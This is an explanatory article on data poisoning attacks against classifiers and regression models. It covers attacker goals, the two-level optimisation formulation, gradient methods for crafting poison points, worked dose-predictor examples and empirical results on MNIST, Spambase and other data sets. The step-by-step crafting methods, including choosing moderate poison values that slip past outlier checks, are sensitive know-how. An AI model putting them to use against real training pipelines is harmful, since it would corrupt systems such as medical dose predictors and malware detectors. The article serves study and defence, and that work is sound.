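# Targeted and error-maximising data poisoning in classification and regression

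## Data poisoning and the attacker's possible aims

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants false or altered examples in the data from which a machine-learning system learns. The attacker does not need to tamper with the finished model, because its developers train it on the bad data themselves. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker leaves training alone and disguises the inputs to a finished model, as spammers do when they misspell telltale words. The current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

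Many systems learn from data that strangers supply, which gives attackers an opportunity to poison them. PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware, lets its users confirm or dispute each verdict. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out that a malicious user could gradually spoil the detector with wrong feedback. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) describe a similar risk in medicine, where someone who controls a few devices could submit invented sensor readings to a model that guides the treatment of many patients.

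### Models, losses and poison points

Each training example pairs a list of numbers describing a case, the features x, with the right answer for that case, y. A model is a function that uses adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, to turn features into a prediction. Training requires a loss, a rule that assigns a number to each combination of prediction and right answer. The loss is normally non-negative, and zero when the prediction is right, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) set out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. Training means finding the parameters that minimise the loss over the whole training set. Many methods add a penalty on complicated models or large parameters, which discourages the model from memorising its examples. The procedure rests on the assumption that future cases will resemble the training set, and a poisoner deliberately breaks that assumption.

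In classification, a model predicts a label from a fixed list. In a spam filter, for example, the features record which words a message contains, and the label is either "spam" or "legitimate". The number of wrong labels measures a classifier's performance, but this number changes in jumps, so training usually uses a smooth surrogate loss instead, such as the log-loss, which grows as the model assigns the correct label a lower probability.

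In regression the answer is a number, which statisticians call the response. For example, Jagielski and colleagues study a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Their models are linear, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and θ consists of the weights and the constant. The usual loss is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between predicted and true numbers. If the right dose is 3 mg, a prediction of 5 mg has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 3.1 mg has a squared error of 0.01. Numerical predictions can be wrong by different amounts, unlike a misfiled email, so a specific error is harder to define for numbers than for labels.

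A poison point is a training example that the attacker has inserted or altered; the other examples are clean. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example for the spam filter. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and knows that the filter's owner periodically retrains it on new mail. The spammer first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both texts contain the same words, so a filter that looks at words singly cannot tell them apart. After training on the harmless version as legitimate mail, the filter may let the pitch through. For the dose predictor, a poison point would be an invented patient record with a dose chosen by the attacker.

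### Three questions about an attack

Muñoz-González and colleagues describe an attacker's goal by the security property the attack violates, the inputs it concerns and the wrong output the attacker wants. An attack violates integrity if malicious activity gets past the system without disrupting normal operation, availability if the system stops working properly for its legitimate users, and privacy if the attacker obtains private information about the system, its users or its data. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants mistakes on a specific set of samples, such as those of one user, and indiscriminate if mistakes on any sample will do. It is error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong class, and error-generic if any wrong class will do.

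Muñoz-González and colleagues added the question about the wrong output to the frameworks they built on. Those frameworks dealt with two classes, so a wrong answer could only be the other class. A spam filter that errs on a legitimate message, for example, has to call it spam. With three or more classes, an attacker can choose the wrong output independently of the inputs. A program that reads handwritten digits, with ten possible labels, illustrates every combination.

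| | Any wrong digit will do (error-generic) | One particular wrong digit (error-specific) |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen inputs (targeted)** | The 7s in one customer's handwriting come out as anything but 7 | The 7s in that customer's handwriting come out as 1 |
| **All inputs (indiscriminate)** | As many digits as possible come out wrong, whoever wrote them | As many digits as possible come out as 0, whoever wrote them |

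In an error-maximising attack, the attacker wants the model to make as many mistakes as possible, of any kind. Researchers also call this an indiscriminate, untargeted or availability attack.

The word "targeted" causes more trouble, because researchers use it to describe both which inputs an attack affects and which wrong output it aims for. Muñoz-González and colleagues use it for inputs. In a footnote, they mention that some work on test-time attacks calls an attack targeted when it aims at a specific wrong class, and they avoid that usage because it invites confusion. Biggio and Roli (2017) repeat the caution in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field. An attack that makes a classifier misread one customer's 7s as any other digit is targeted if the word refers to inputs, but untargeted if it refers to outputs. The reverse is true of an attack that makes the classifier read everybody's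 digits as 0. A claim about "targeted poisoning" is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies whether the target is a set of inputs, an output, or both.

### How integrity and availability changed their meaning

The distinction between integrity and availability attacks goes back to a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues on attacks against security systems, mainly network intrusion detectors. In that paper, an integrity attack makes the detector classify intrusions as normal (false negatives). An availability attack causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable and its administrators may switch it off. The paper already combined this distinction with the one between targeted and indiscriminate attacks, so an availability attack could also be targeted if it made the system unusable for only one person or service.

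By 2010 Barreno and colleagues had narrowed their definition of availability attacks to denial of service, "usually via false positives". In their example, a merchant wants an intrusion detector to block the customers of a competitor's web store. These definitions depend on false positives and false negatives, so they apply only to models with two classes, one of which means "harmful". Barreno and colleagues acknowledged this and left models with more classes, or with real-valued outputs, to future work.

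The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues keeps the terms "availability" and "integrity" but ties them less closely to particular kinds of error. It defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of other users' timely and reliable access to a system's services, and an integrity violation as forcing the system to produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective. For poisoning, it also distinguishes the two by how many samples are affected. Availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all samples, while targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a small number of samples and counts as an integrity violation. Backdoor poisoning, which causes mistakes only on inputs that carry a planted pattern, is also an integrity violation. Jagielski and colleagues make a similar distinction for regression, where an availability attack affects predictions indiscriminately and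 an integrity attack causes specific mispredictions while preserving the predictions on other test samples.

The older and newer definitions sometimes conflict. If someone poisons a spam filter so that it blocks a single message from a rival firm, this is a targeted availability attack under the 2010 definitions, because the filter blocks a legitimate message. Under NIST's definitions it would be targeted poisoning, which is classed as an integrity attack. NIST's scheme also has no separate dimension for error specificity, so it cannot by itself distinguish the two columns of the digit table. For poisoning that aims at wrong predictions, the label "integrity" or "availability" adds little once the questions about inputs and outputs have been answered.

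In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) classify attacks by technique rather than by aim, and group five of NIST's poisoning entries into one class, "data poisoning". They object that a classification by objectives lists the same technique several times. The objection is fair for a practitioner who wants a short list of threats, but classifying by technique alone does not help predict where the poison points will lie, because two attackers with the same technique and different aims will choose different points.

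### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The mathematical form of the attack makes the role of the aim explicit. Jagielski and colleagues, and Muñoz-González and colleagues in other letters, write poisoning as one optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

Choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ*),

where θ* minimises L(D_train ∪ D_p, θ).

D_train is the set of clean training examples, D_p is the set of poison points, and the learner trains on their union, D_train ∪ D_p. L is the learner's training loss, including any penalty. θ is any setting of the parameters, and θ* is the setting that training produces. The second line is the inner problem, which is ordinary training by a learner unaware that some of the data are false. W, in the first line, is the outer objective, the score the attacker wants to maximise. The attacker computes it by evaluating the trained model on D′, a set of examples that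 contains no poison points.

The attacker cannot set θ* directly. A change to D_p affects W only through retraining, which makes it laborious to compute the gradient, the direction in which to move each poison point.

The attacker's aim changes only W and D′, and the inner problem stays the same. For an error-maximising attack, D′ is an ordinary clean sample and W is the model's loss on it. If the attacker cares only about certain inputs, D′ can consist of just those. For an error-specific attack, Muñoz-González and colleagues replace the true labels in D′ with the wrong labels the attacker wants and put a minus sign in front of the loss. Maximising W then means minimising the loss, so the attacker wants the model to fit the false labels as well as possible. Examples whose predictions the attacker would rather leave undisturbed stay in D′ with their true labels.

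As an example, suppose a toy dose predictor ignores all features and gives every patient the same dose θ. The four clean training records have doses of 3, 4, 4 and 5 mg, so the θ with the smallest squared error is their average, 4 mg. The attacker may add one record with a dose y between 0 and 10 mg, and training then yields θ* = (16 + y)/5. Let D′ be four other patients whose correct doses are also 3, 4, 4 and 5 mg.

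An attacker who wants the largest possible error takes W to be the MSE on D′. The best choice is y = 10, which raises the predicted dose to 5.2 mg and the MSE from 0.5 to 1.94, whereas y = 0 would raise the MSE only to 1.14. Another attacker wants the model to predict a dose of exactly 4.6 mg. This attacker replaces every dose in D′ with 4.6, takes W to be minus the MSE, and finds that y = 7 is best. Although both attackers face the same clean records, training procedure and permitted range, the second attacker's record is moderate, so a check for outlying doses would be less likely to catch it than the first attacker's extreme one.

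### What the attacker knows and controls

An attacker must know the training data, the features, and the learning algorithm with its loss to solve the two-level problem exactly. Researchers call this perfect knowledge, or a white-box attack, and usually assume that the attacker also knows the trained parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to find the worst that could happen. Barreno and colleagues (2010) defend the assumption as common practice in computer security, where overestimating an attacker is safer than underestimating one.

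An attacker with less knowledge works with substitutes. Someone who lacks the training data can collect similar data elsewhere, train a model on them and compute the poison points against that model. Someone who does not know the learning algorithm, or cannot solve the poisoning problem for it, can use a different algorithm as a stand-in. In either case the attack succeeds only if the poison points transfer, meaning that they also harm the real model. The names for these situations vary. If the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the training data, Jagielski and colleagues call the attack black-box, while Biggio and Roli call it gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, who can at most query the model. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge at all, because anyone who knows what a system is for also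 knows roughly what kind of data its developers trained it on.

The attacker's control over the data limits the choice of D_p, including the number of poison points. If an attacker adds p poison points to n clean examples, the training set has N = n + p members and the poisoning rate is p/N. This differs from the ratio p/n. For example, adding 25 poison points to 100 clean examples gives a ratio of 25% but a poisoning rate of 20%. Jagielski and colleagues define both quantities, though their formula for the rate misprints p/N as n/N. They say earlier studies rarely used poisoning rates above 20%, because an attacker who contributes to a crowdsourced data set or to network traffic can reasonably control only a small part of it.

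A second limit is that the features and response of each poison point must lie within a feasible range. Jagielski and colleagues scale all their data to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker place poison points anywhere in that range.

An attacker who can add training data may not control its labels or responses. Malware analysts, for example, often receive files from the public and label them with antivirus signatures, so an attacker can submit a file but cannot choose its label. NIST calls an attack under this restriction clean-label poisoning. Muñoz-González and colleagues consider the restriction typical. Under it, the attacker has to craft each poison point so that others will give it the desired label. In their study of regression, Jagielski and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can set the response of every poison point as freely as its features.

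## How an attacker's objective is turned into poison points

An attacker could look for poison points by trial and error, retraining the model on each candidate and keeping the one that scores best on the outer objective W. But a single image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels to vary, so a blind search would take far too long. Most attacks instead take one candidate and improve it step by step, following the gradient of W. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, introduced this method for support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Later attacks on other classifiers and on regression models use much the same loop:

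1. Copy a training example and change its label. The copy is the first version of the poison point, x_c.
2. Train the model on the clean examples and the poison point together.
3. Evaluate W on the trained model.
4. Compute the gradient of W with respect to the features of x_c, and move x_c a short distance in that direction.
5. If a feature has left its feasible range, move it back to the nearest permitted value. Researchers call this projection.
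6. Return to step 2, and stop once W no longer improves noticeably.

With several poison points, the attacker can run the loop on one point at a time, holding the others fixed, and make several passes over the set. The step length in the fourth line varies between attacks. Biggio and colleagues keep it small and constant because recomputing the SVM after a long step can take a lot of computation, whereas Jagielski and colleagues search along the gradient for a good step length. When Biggio and colleagues started from a handwritten 7 labelled as a 1, the lower stroke of the 7 gradually straightened until it resembled a 1.

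### Differentiating through training

Because W depends on x_c only through the trained parameters θ*, the chain rule gives

dW/dx_c = (dθ*/dx_c) · (dW/dθ).

The first factor describes how the trained parameters would change if the attacker moved the poison point slightly and the learner retrained. Measuring it directly would take one extra training run per feature at every step of the loop. The second factor is the ordinary derivative of the attacker's loss.

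If the training loss is convex, meaning that any point where it is flat is a lowest point, implicit differentiation gives the answer without these extra runs. Training ends where the gradient of the training loss is zero:

∇_θ L(x_c, θ*) = 0.

This is the simplest case of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the solution of an optimisation problem with or without constraints. After a small move of x_c, retraining brings the gradient back to zero, so its total change must also be zero. That change has two parts, one from the poison point and one from the parameters as they adjust:

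M + (dθ*/dx_c) · H = 0.

M is the mixed second derivative, the rate at which the training gradient changes when x_c moves and the parameters stay put. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and gives the rate at which the training gradient changes when the parameters move. Solving for the unknown factor gives

dθ*/dx_c = −M H⁻¹, and therefore dW/dx_c = −M H⁻¹ (dW/dθ).

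The formula requires the Hessian to have an inverse, which a penalty on large parameters can guarantee. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) shows this for logistic regression, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared parameters, the Hessian is XᵀΓX + 2λI. X holds the features of all the training examples, I is the identity matrix, and Γ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each example is m(1 − m), where m is the probability the model gives that example. The entries of Γ are never negative, so the loss curves upwards by at least 2λ in every direction. The inverse therefore exists, and training has exactly one solution.

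SVMs require more care. Their KKT conditions divide the training examples into three groups: those on the margin, those that violate it, and those far enough away to have no influence on the model. The solution changes smoothly only while every example stays in its group, which is another reason to take short steps. If the poison point moves into the group without influence, the attack stops making progress, so Biggio and colleagues advise starting the point well inside the margin.

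### A worked example with one parameter

Suppose a dose predictor multiplies a single feature x by a single parameter θ. The three clean records, written as (x, dose), are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 4), so training on them gives θ = 2. The attacker copies the first record, changes its dose to 0 and may set its feature x_c anywhere between 0 and 2. If L is half the sum of the squared errors over all four records, its derivative with respect to θ is (9 + x_c²)θ − 18. When x_c = 1, the derivative is zero at θ* = 1.8.

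The mixed derivative M is 2θ*x_c = 3.6 and the Hessian H is 9 + x_c² = 10, so dθ*/dx_c = −3.6/10 = −0.36. Moving x_c from 1 to 1.1 should therefore lower θ* by about 0.036, to 1.764, and retraining gives 1.763.

Suppose an error-maximising attacker defines W as the squared error on a held-out record with x = 2 and a correct dose of 4. The poisoned model predicts 3.6, so W = 0.16 and dW/dθ = −1.6. The gradient of W with respect to the poison point x_c is (−0.36)(−1.6) = 0.576. If the attacker moves x_c by this amount, to 1.576, and retrains, W rises to 0.75. The next gradient is 1.49, which would move x_c to about 3.07, so projection returns it to 2, the edge of the feasible range. W is then 1.51, and the loop ends because the gradient still points outside the range.

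Suppose a second attacker starts from the same poison point but wants a prediction of exactly 3.8 on the same held-out record. W is now minus the squared distance between the prediction and 3.8, so dW/dθ = 0.8 and the gradient is (−0.36)(0.8) = −0.288. The point moves in the opposite direction and, with suitably short steps, settles near x_c = 0.69, where θ* = 1.9. Both attackers use the same M and H, and their different aims enter only through dW/dθ.

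### Cheaper ways to compute the gradient

A model with d parameters has a Hessian with d² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to d³. The convolutional network (a neural network for images) that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has more than 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian would have over 200 billion entries. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) calls the exact method infeasible for deep networks for these reasons.

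The attacker needs only the vector v = H⁻¹(dW/dθ), so one remedy is to solve Hv = dW/dθ for v without computing H⁻¹. The conjugate gradient method does this by repeatedly multiplying H by trial vectors z. Each product Hz takes little computation and can be approximated without forming H. The attacker computes the training gradient at θ* and at θ* + hz for a small number h, subtracts the first from the second and divides by h.

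The learner must still train until the gradient is zero, because the derivation assumes that condition. If training in the dose example stops at θ = 1.9 instead of 1.8, the same formula gives 0.304 instead of 0.576, so a parameter error of about 6% nearly halves the result. The problem is worse for neural networks, because developers often stop training them well before the gradient reaches zero.

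Back-gradient optimisation, which Muñoz-González and colleagues adapted from research on tuning training settings, drops the zero-gradient condition. It treats training as a sequence of T steps, each of the form

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇_θ L(x_c, θ_t),

where η is the step size. The final parameters θ_T are then a long but explicit function of x_c, and the attacker can apply the chain rule from the last step back to the first. In the dose example, with η = 0.05 and training from θ = 0, five steps give dθ_T/dx_c = −0.29 and ten give −0.356, close to the exact −0.36. Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 steps in their main experiments.

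The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, and storing them all can exhaust memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead recompute them by running gradient descent in reverse. To undo each step, their published algorithm adds back the gradient at the parameters after the step rather than before it, so it retraces the path closely only if the steps are small.

Back-gradient optimisation gives only an approximate gradient, because it works from a partly trained model and the victim may train for longer or from a different starting point. It also requires a learner that updates its parameters smoothly, which rules out decision trees, for example. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) compares how the computational requirements grow.

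| Method | Time grows with | Memory for the model grows with | Needs fully trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the Hessian | d³ | d² | Yes |
| Conjugate gradient with Hessian-vector products | (S + √κ)d | d | Yes |
| Backward pass through T steps | Td | Td if every step is stored | No |

Here S is the number of steps in full training, and κ is large when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. The attacker can also apply the chain rule forwards during training, which avoids storing past steps but multiplies the computation by the number of poison features. This makes it a poor choice for attacks with many such features.

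*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) still uses truncated training to attack both linear regression and neural networks that predict numbers. Researchers also continue to study how much compute the Hessian requires, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses data poisoning as a test case for an approximation that needs less.

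Other attacks avoid differentiating through training. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes one in which the attacker first picks bad parameters, then looks for poison points that make the training gradient zero at those parameters. This is much faster, but the attack can be only as damaging as the parameters the attacker picked. Gradient matching, a method for targeted attacks on neural networks, also avoids differentiating through training.

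### Why the label stays fixed

The loop changes only the features of a poison point. In attacks on classifiers, the attacker picks the label at the start and keeps it, a choice that Biggio and colleagues describe as "arbitrary but fixed". Gradients can't guide the choice of label because they describe the effect of very small changes, and a label from a finite list, such as "spam" or "legitimate", can't change by a small amount.

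With one poison point, an attacker can easily run the loop once for each possible label and keep the best result. With 20 points and two classes, there are 2²⁰ ways to assign the labels, more than a million. Researchers therefore assign labels by simple rules. Muñoz-González and colleagues flip the labels of copied examples, and Costa and colleagues alternate between the two classes. The loop then improves the features for that assignment only. In regression the response is a number, so the attacker can optimise it together with the features.

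Features can also be categories, such as a house's neighbourhood, which data sets usually record as a row of zeros with a single 1. According to *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025), earlier attacks on regression treated these entries as ordinary numbers and rounded them afterwards. The paper's own attack chooses the categories explicitly. It produced a higher mean squared error than the previous benchmark attack on both data sets tested, so the earlier attack had made the models look more robust than they were.

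### Local optima and what a weak attack proves

Even with exact gradients, the loop finds only a local optimum, a poison point that no small move can improve but that can still do little damage. In the dose example, if the attacker fixes the poison record's dose at 2 instead of 0, the record agrees with the clean data at x_c = 1 and does no harm there. Short steps from any start between 0 and 1 lead to x_c ≈ 0.49, where the squared error on the held-out record is only 0.012, while short steps from any start between 1 and 2 lead to x_c = 2, where the error is 0.38, more than 30 times as large. An attacker who tried only the first region would wrongly conclude that the model is hard to poison.

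This happens even though the training loss in the example is convex in θ, because that convexity does not make W well behaved as a function of x_c. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note in both papers that the two-level problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Restarting the loop from several points improves the odds of finding a strong attack but cannot show that no stronger one exists.

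The damage an attack does is therefore a lower bound on what the best attack could do. Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poison points to 1,000 training images and found no significant increase in their convolutional network's error. Under the same conditions, their attack raised a logistic classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. They suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, at least in this simple case, and call for a more systematic study. But the search may equally have failed to find more damaging points, since the network's loss is not convex and the gradients came from truncated training.

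Showing that a model is robust requires an upper bound on the damage any permitted attack can do. Costa and colleagues look for one with a global solver, a program that divides the range of possible attacks into regions and bounds the damage in each. They then compare the upper bound with the damage from the strongest attack the solver has found. If the two are equal, no stronger attack exists, and if the bound is 20% higher, another attack could do at most 20% more damage than the one found.

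In tests on eight data sets with at most 57 features each and a one-hour limit per run, their reformulation gave much tighter bounds than the standard KKT version, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues could solve only toy examples of their regression problem to a proven optimum, according to Costa and colleagues. A proof of optimality would apply only to the chosen objective, number of poison points and assignment of labels, so an attacker who labelled the points differently might do more damage.

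## Raising a classifier's overall error

In an error-maximising attack on a classifier, D′ is a clean validation set of m examples with their true labels, and W is the average surrogate loss ℓ on it:

W(D′, θ*) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(θ*; x_k, y_k).

For logistic classifiers and neural networks, ℓ is usually the log-loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the true label. Against SVMs, Biggio and colleagues used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the true label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is a score whose sign gives the predicted label. The hinge loss is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as they move to the wrong side. Neither loss depends on which wrong label the model prefers, so the objective is error-generic.

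An attacker could try to avoid the two-level problem by maximising the learner's own training loss, measured on the clean and poison data together. This is easier to compute, but the poison points then contribute to W. An attack can therefore score well by adding points the model cannot fit, even if its other predictions don't change. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* compares the two objectives on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Maximising the loss on clean validation data lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 percentage points, whereas maximising the shared training loss raised accuracy by 0.42 points.

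### A higher loss without more mistakes

Poisoning can raise the surrogate loss without increasing the number of mistakes. Suppose a two-class model gives an example's true label a probability of 0.1, so it already misclassifies the example, with a log-loss of 2.3. If poisoning lowers the probability to 0.001, the log-loss rises to 6.9, but the example still counts as one mistake.

An attacker who maximises the surrogate may therefore choose the less harmful of two attacks. Suppose there are ten validation examples. The first attack leaves the true-label probability at 0.9 for nine of them and lowers it to 0.001 for the tenth, which gives one mistake and an average log-loss of 0.79. The second leaves it at 0.9 for seven and lowers it to 0.4 for the other three, which gives three mistakes but an average log-loss of 0.35. Maximising W selects the first attack.

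In simple cases, the surrogate loss and the classification error agree reasonably well. Biggio and colleagues drew two classes of points in a plane and retrained an SVM with one poison point at each position on a grid in turn. The positions that produced a high hinge loss also tended to produce many mistakes. Muñoz-González and colleagues made a similar comparison with three classes and a logistic classifier, and also judged the surrogate a good approximation. Both tests used a single poison point in two dimensions, so they provide little evidence about attacks with many points and hundreds of features.

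The error rate also cannot exceed 100%, because each example counts as at most one mistake. A classifier becomes useless well before that. With two equally common classes, random guessing is wrong half the time, and an owner who noticed an error rate of 90% could reverse every answer. With ten equally common classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The log-loss and hinge loss have no upper limit, so late in an attack W may keep rising mainly because the scores of already misclassified examples move further in the wrong direction. For a linear SVM, W can grow without limit as the poison point moves away from the clean data, so Biggio and colleagues had to confine the point to a bounded region.

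Researchers measure the final damage as an error rate on separate test data, because the attacker has fitted the poison points to the validation set. Biggio and colleagues found that the validation error generally overstated the damage.

### Early experiments on small training sets

In the first experiments, in 2012, Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to distinguish 7s from 1s, 9s from 8s, and 4s from 0s in MNIST, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs they chose as examples, one poison point, about 1% of the training set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

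These runs were favourable to the attacker. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later account of the experiment, the researchers started the search five times and kept the best result. They also ran a broader test with several poison points and averaged the results over randomly drawn data sets. The attacker needed at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20% in that test, and the results varied widely between runs.

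In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked spam filters trained on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words. They used 100 emails for training, 400 for validation and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The error of the two linear filters, a logistic classifier and Adaline (which fits a linear score to the labels by least squares), rose to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. A filter that passed every email would have an error of 39%, since 39% of the emails are spam, so the poisoned filters were not much better than having no filter.

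A small neural network with ten hidden units did somewhat better than the linear classifiers on Spambase, with an error of up to 25%. But on a second data set, of ransomware and harmless programs, it seemed as vulnerable as they were. Poison points computed against one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other. They did less, but still noticeable, damage to the network. Points computed against the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

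The same researchers also attacked a logistic classifier that recognises all ten MNIST digits, with 1,000 images each for training and validation and 8,000 for testing. They copied training images, gave them random wrong labels and optimised the pixels to raise the overall error. Adding 60 of these images, a poisoning rate just under 6%, almost doubled the error. The attack affected all ten digits, although 5s were easier to poison than the others. An error-specific attack in the same study mainly affected 8s.

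For comparison, the researchers added the same number of images with random wrong labels and unchanged pixels. These did much less harm, so most of the damage came from optimising the pixels. A developer who tests a model only against random labelling mistakes will therefore underestimate the harm a deliberate attacker can do.

These results are now of historical interest because their training sets were tiny. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* repeats the 2012 and 2017 attacks on larger samples of 1s and 7s, always adding 3 poison points per 100 clean examples. Both attacks became less effective as the training set grew. On the full ten-digit MNIST data, at the same ratio, the 2017 attack lowered a logistic classifier's accuracy from 92.35% to 89.82%, which increased its error by about a third.

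### Which data sets resist poisoning

The size of the training set is only part of the explanation. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on undefended linear classifiers, again with 3 poison points per 100 clean examples. The attacks usually did about the same damage on any one data set, but the damage differed greatly between data sets.

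To explain the differences, Suya and colleagues used the fact that a linear classifier reduces each example to one number, a weighted sum of its features. They took the weights from a classifier trained on clean data and measured three quantities along that single scale:

- the separation, which is the distance between the averages of the two classes;
- the spread, which is the standard deviation within the classes;
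- the length of the feasible range, which is the distance between the lowest and highest values a poison point may take.

The table gives the results for linear SVMs. Adult contains census records, Dogfish contains pictures of dogs and fish, and Enron contains spam and legitimate email.

| Data set | Clean error (%) | Largest increase (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ feasible range |
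|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A classifier's error on clean data is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is to poisoning. Suya and colleagues made a filtered version of the Enron dataset by removing the 3% of emails closest to the classifier's boundary. This reduced the error on clean data from 2.9% to 0.2%, but poisoning did as much damage as before. The classifier for the Adult dataset made many mistakes on clean data, but poisoning added few more.

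A short argument shows why the feasible range matters. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model's total loss cannot exceed what the clean model would incur on the same data. The clean model's loss on a poison point is largest when the point lies at the far end of the feasible range with the wrong label. And because the hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake, the average hinge loss is never below the error rate. Together these facts give

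poisoned error ≤ clean loss + (p/n) × (largest loss on a poison point),

where p/n is the number of poison points per clean example. If the feasible range has length 4, the largest hinge loss is at most 5. With a clean loss of 0.05 and 3 poison points per 100 clean examples, the error cannot exceed 0.05 + 0.03 × 5 = 20%. If the range has length 49, the bound is 155% and therefore says nothing. Well-separated classes with little spread help by making the clean loss small.

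Suya and colleagues also worked out the exact best attack for a simplified case with a single feature. Each class follows a bell curve, and training sets the classifier's boundary and which side is positive, but the size of its weight is fixed. The best attack places every poison point at one of the two ends of the feasible range, with the wrong label.

Suppose the classes are centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a clean error of 2.3%. With 3 poison points per 100 clean examples, their formula implies that the attacker can usually only shift the boundary slightly, raising the error to 2.4%. But if the attacker may place poison points more than about 96 units from the centre, their loss outweighs that of the clean data, and training reverses the classifier, raising the error to 97.7%. The threshold is lower when the classes are closer together, at about 53 units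 for centres at −1 and 1.

Real classifiers can also change the size of their weights, so their error may not jump so suddenly. For real data, Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation between their measures and the damage. They also had to calculate the measures from correctly classified test examples alone, because the many existing errors on Adult would otherwise have obscured the pattern. Still, the feasible range seems to matter a good deal. Dogfish suffered slightly more damage than the pair of 4 and 9, even though its higher ratio of separation to spread would suggest that it is safer. Its feasible range is much longer relative to the separation. A developer can shorten the feasible range by rejecting extreme examples, although some attackers design their points to pass such filters.

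### Re-tuning the model after an attack

The measured damage also depends on λ, a hyperparameter (a setting that developers choose before training) that controls the strength of the penalty on large parameters. Poisoning studies have usually kept λ fixed however much poison the attacker adds, but a real developer may retune it for each new training set.

In their 2023 study of hyperparameters, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues included this tuning in the attack. The developer has a small set of trusted examples and chooses λ to minimise the loss on them. The attacker knows this and chooses poison points to maximise the loss on the same examples, which gives the outer problem

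min over λ, max over D_p, of W(D′, θ*).

The inner problem is still ordinary training with the chosen λ. For logistic regression, a larger λ shrinks the factor H⁻¹ in dθ*/dx_c = −M H⁻¹, so moving a poison point tends to shift the trained parameters less.

Experiments with logistic classifiers and deep networks on three image collections confirmed that fixing λ can give misleading results. If λ is too low, the model looks more vulnerable than it would be after re-tuning, and if it is too high, the model loses accuracy even without an attack. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used the trusted data to choose λ, it rose with the number of poison points and limited the damage. In deep networks, the attack affected the later layers more, and using a different λ for each layer could help.

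The 2012 and 2017 experiments did not re-tune such settings, so they probably overstate the damage to a developer who has trusted data for tuning. Re-tuning may not help as much without trusted data, because the attacker may also have poisoned the examples used for it.

### How much damage deep networks suffer

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* introduced a faster attack in 2022. It calculates the gradient of W with Hessian-vector products and the conjugate gradient method, as described earlier. The attacker trains a second neural network to turn clean images into poison images, so the attack can produce thousands at once instead of moving each poison point separately. The poison images keep their original labels.

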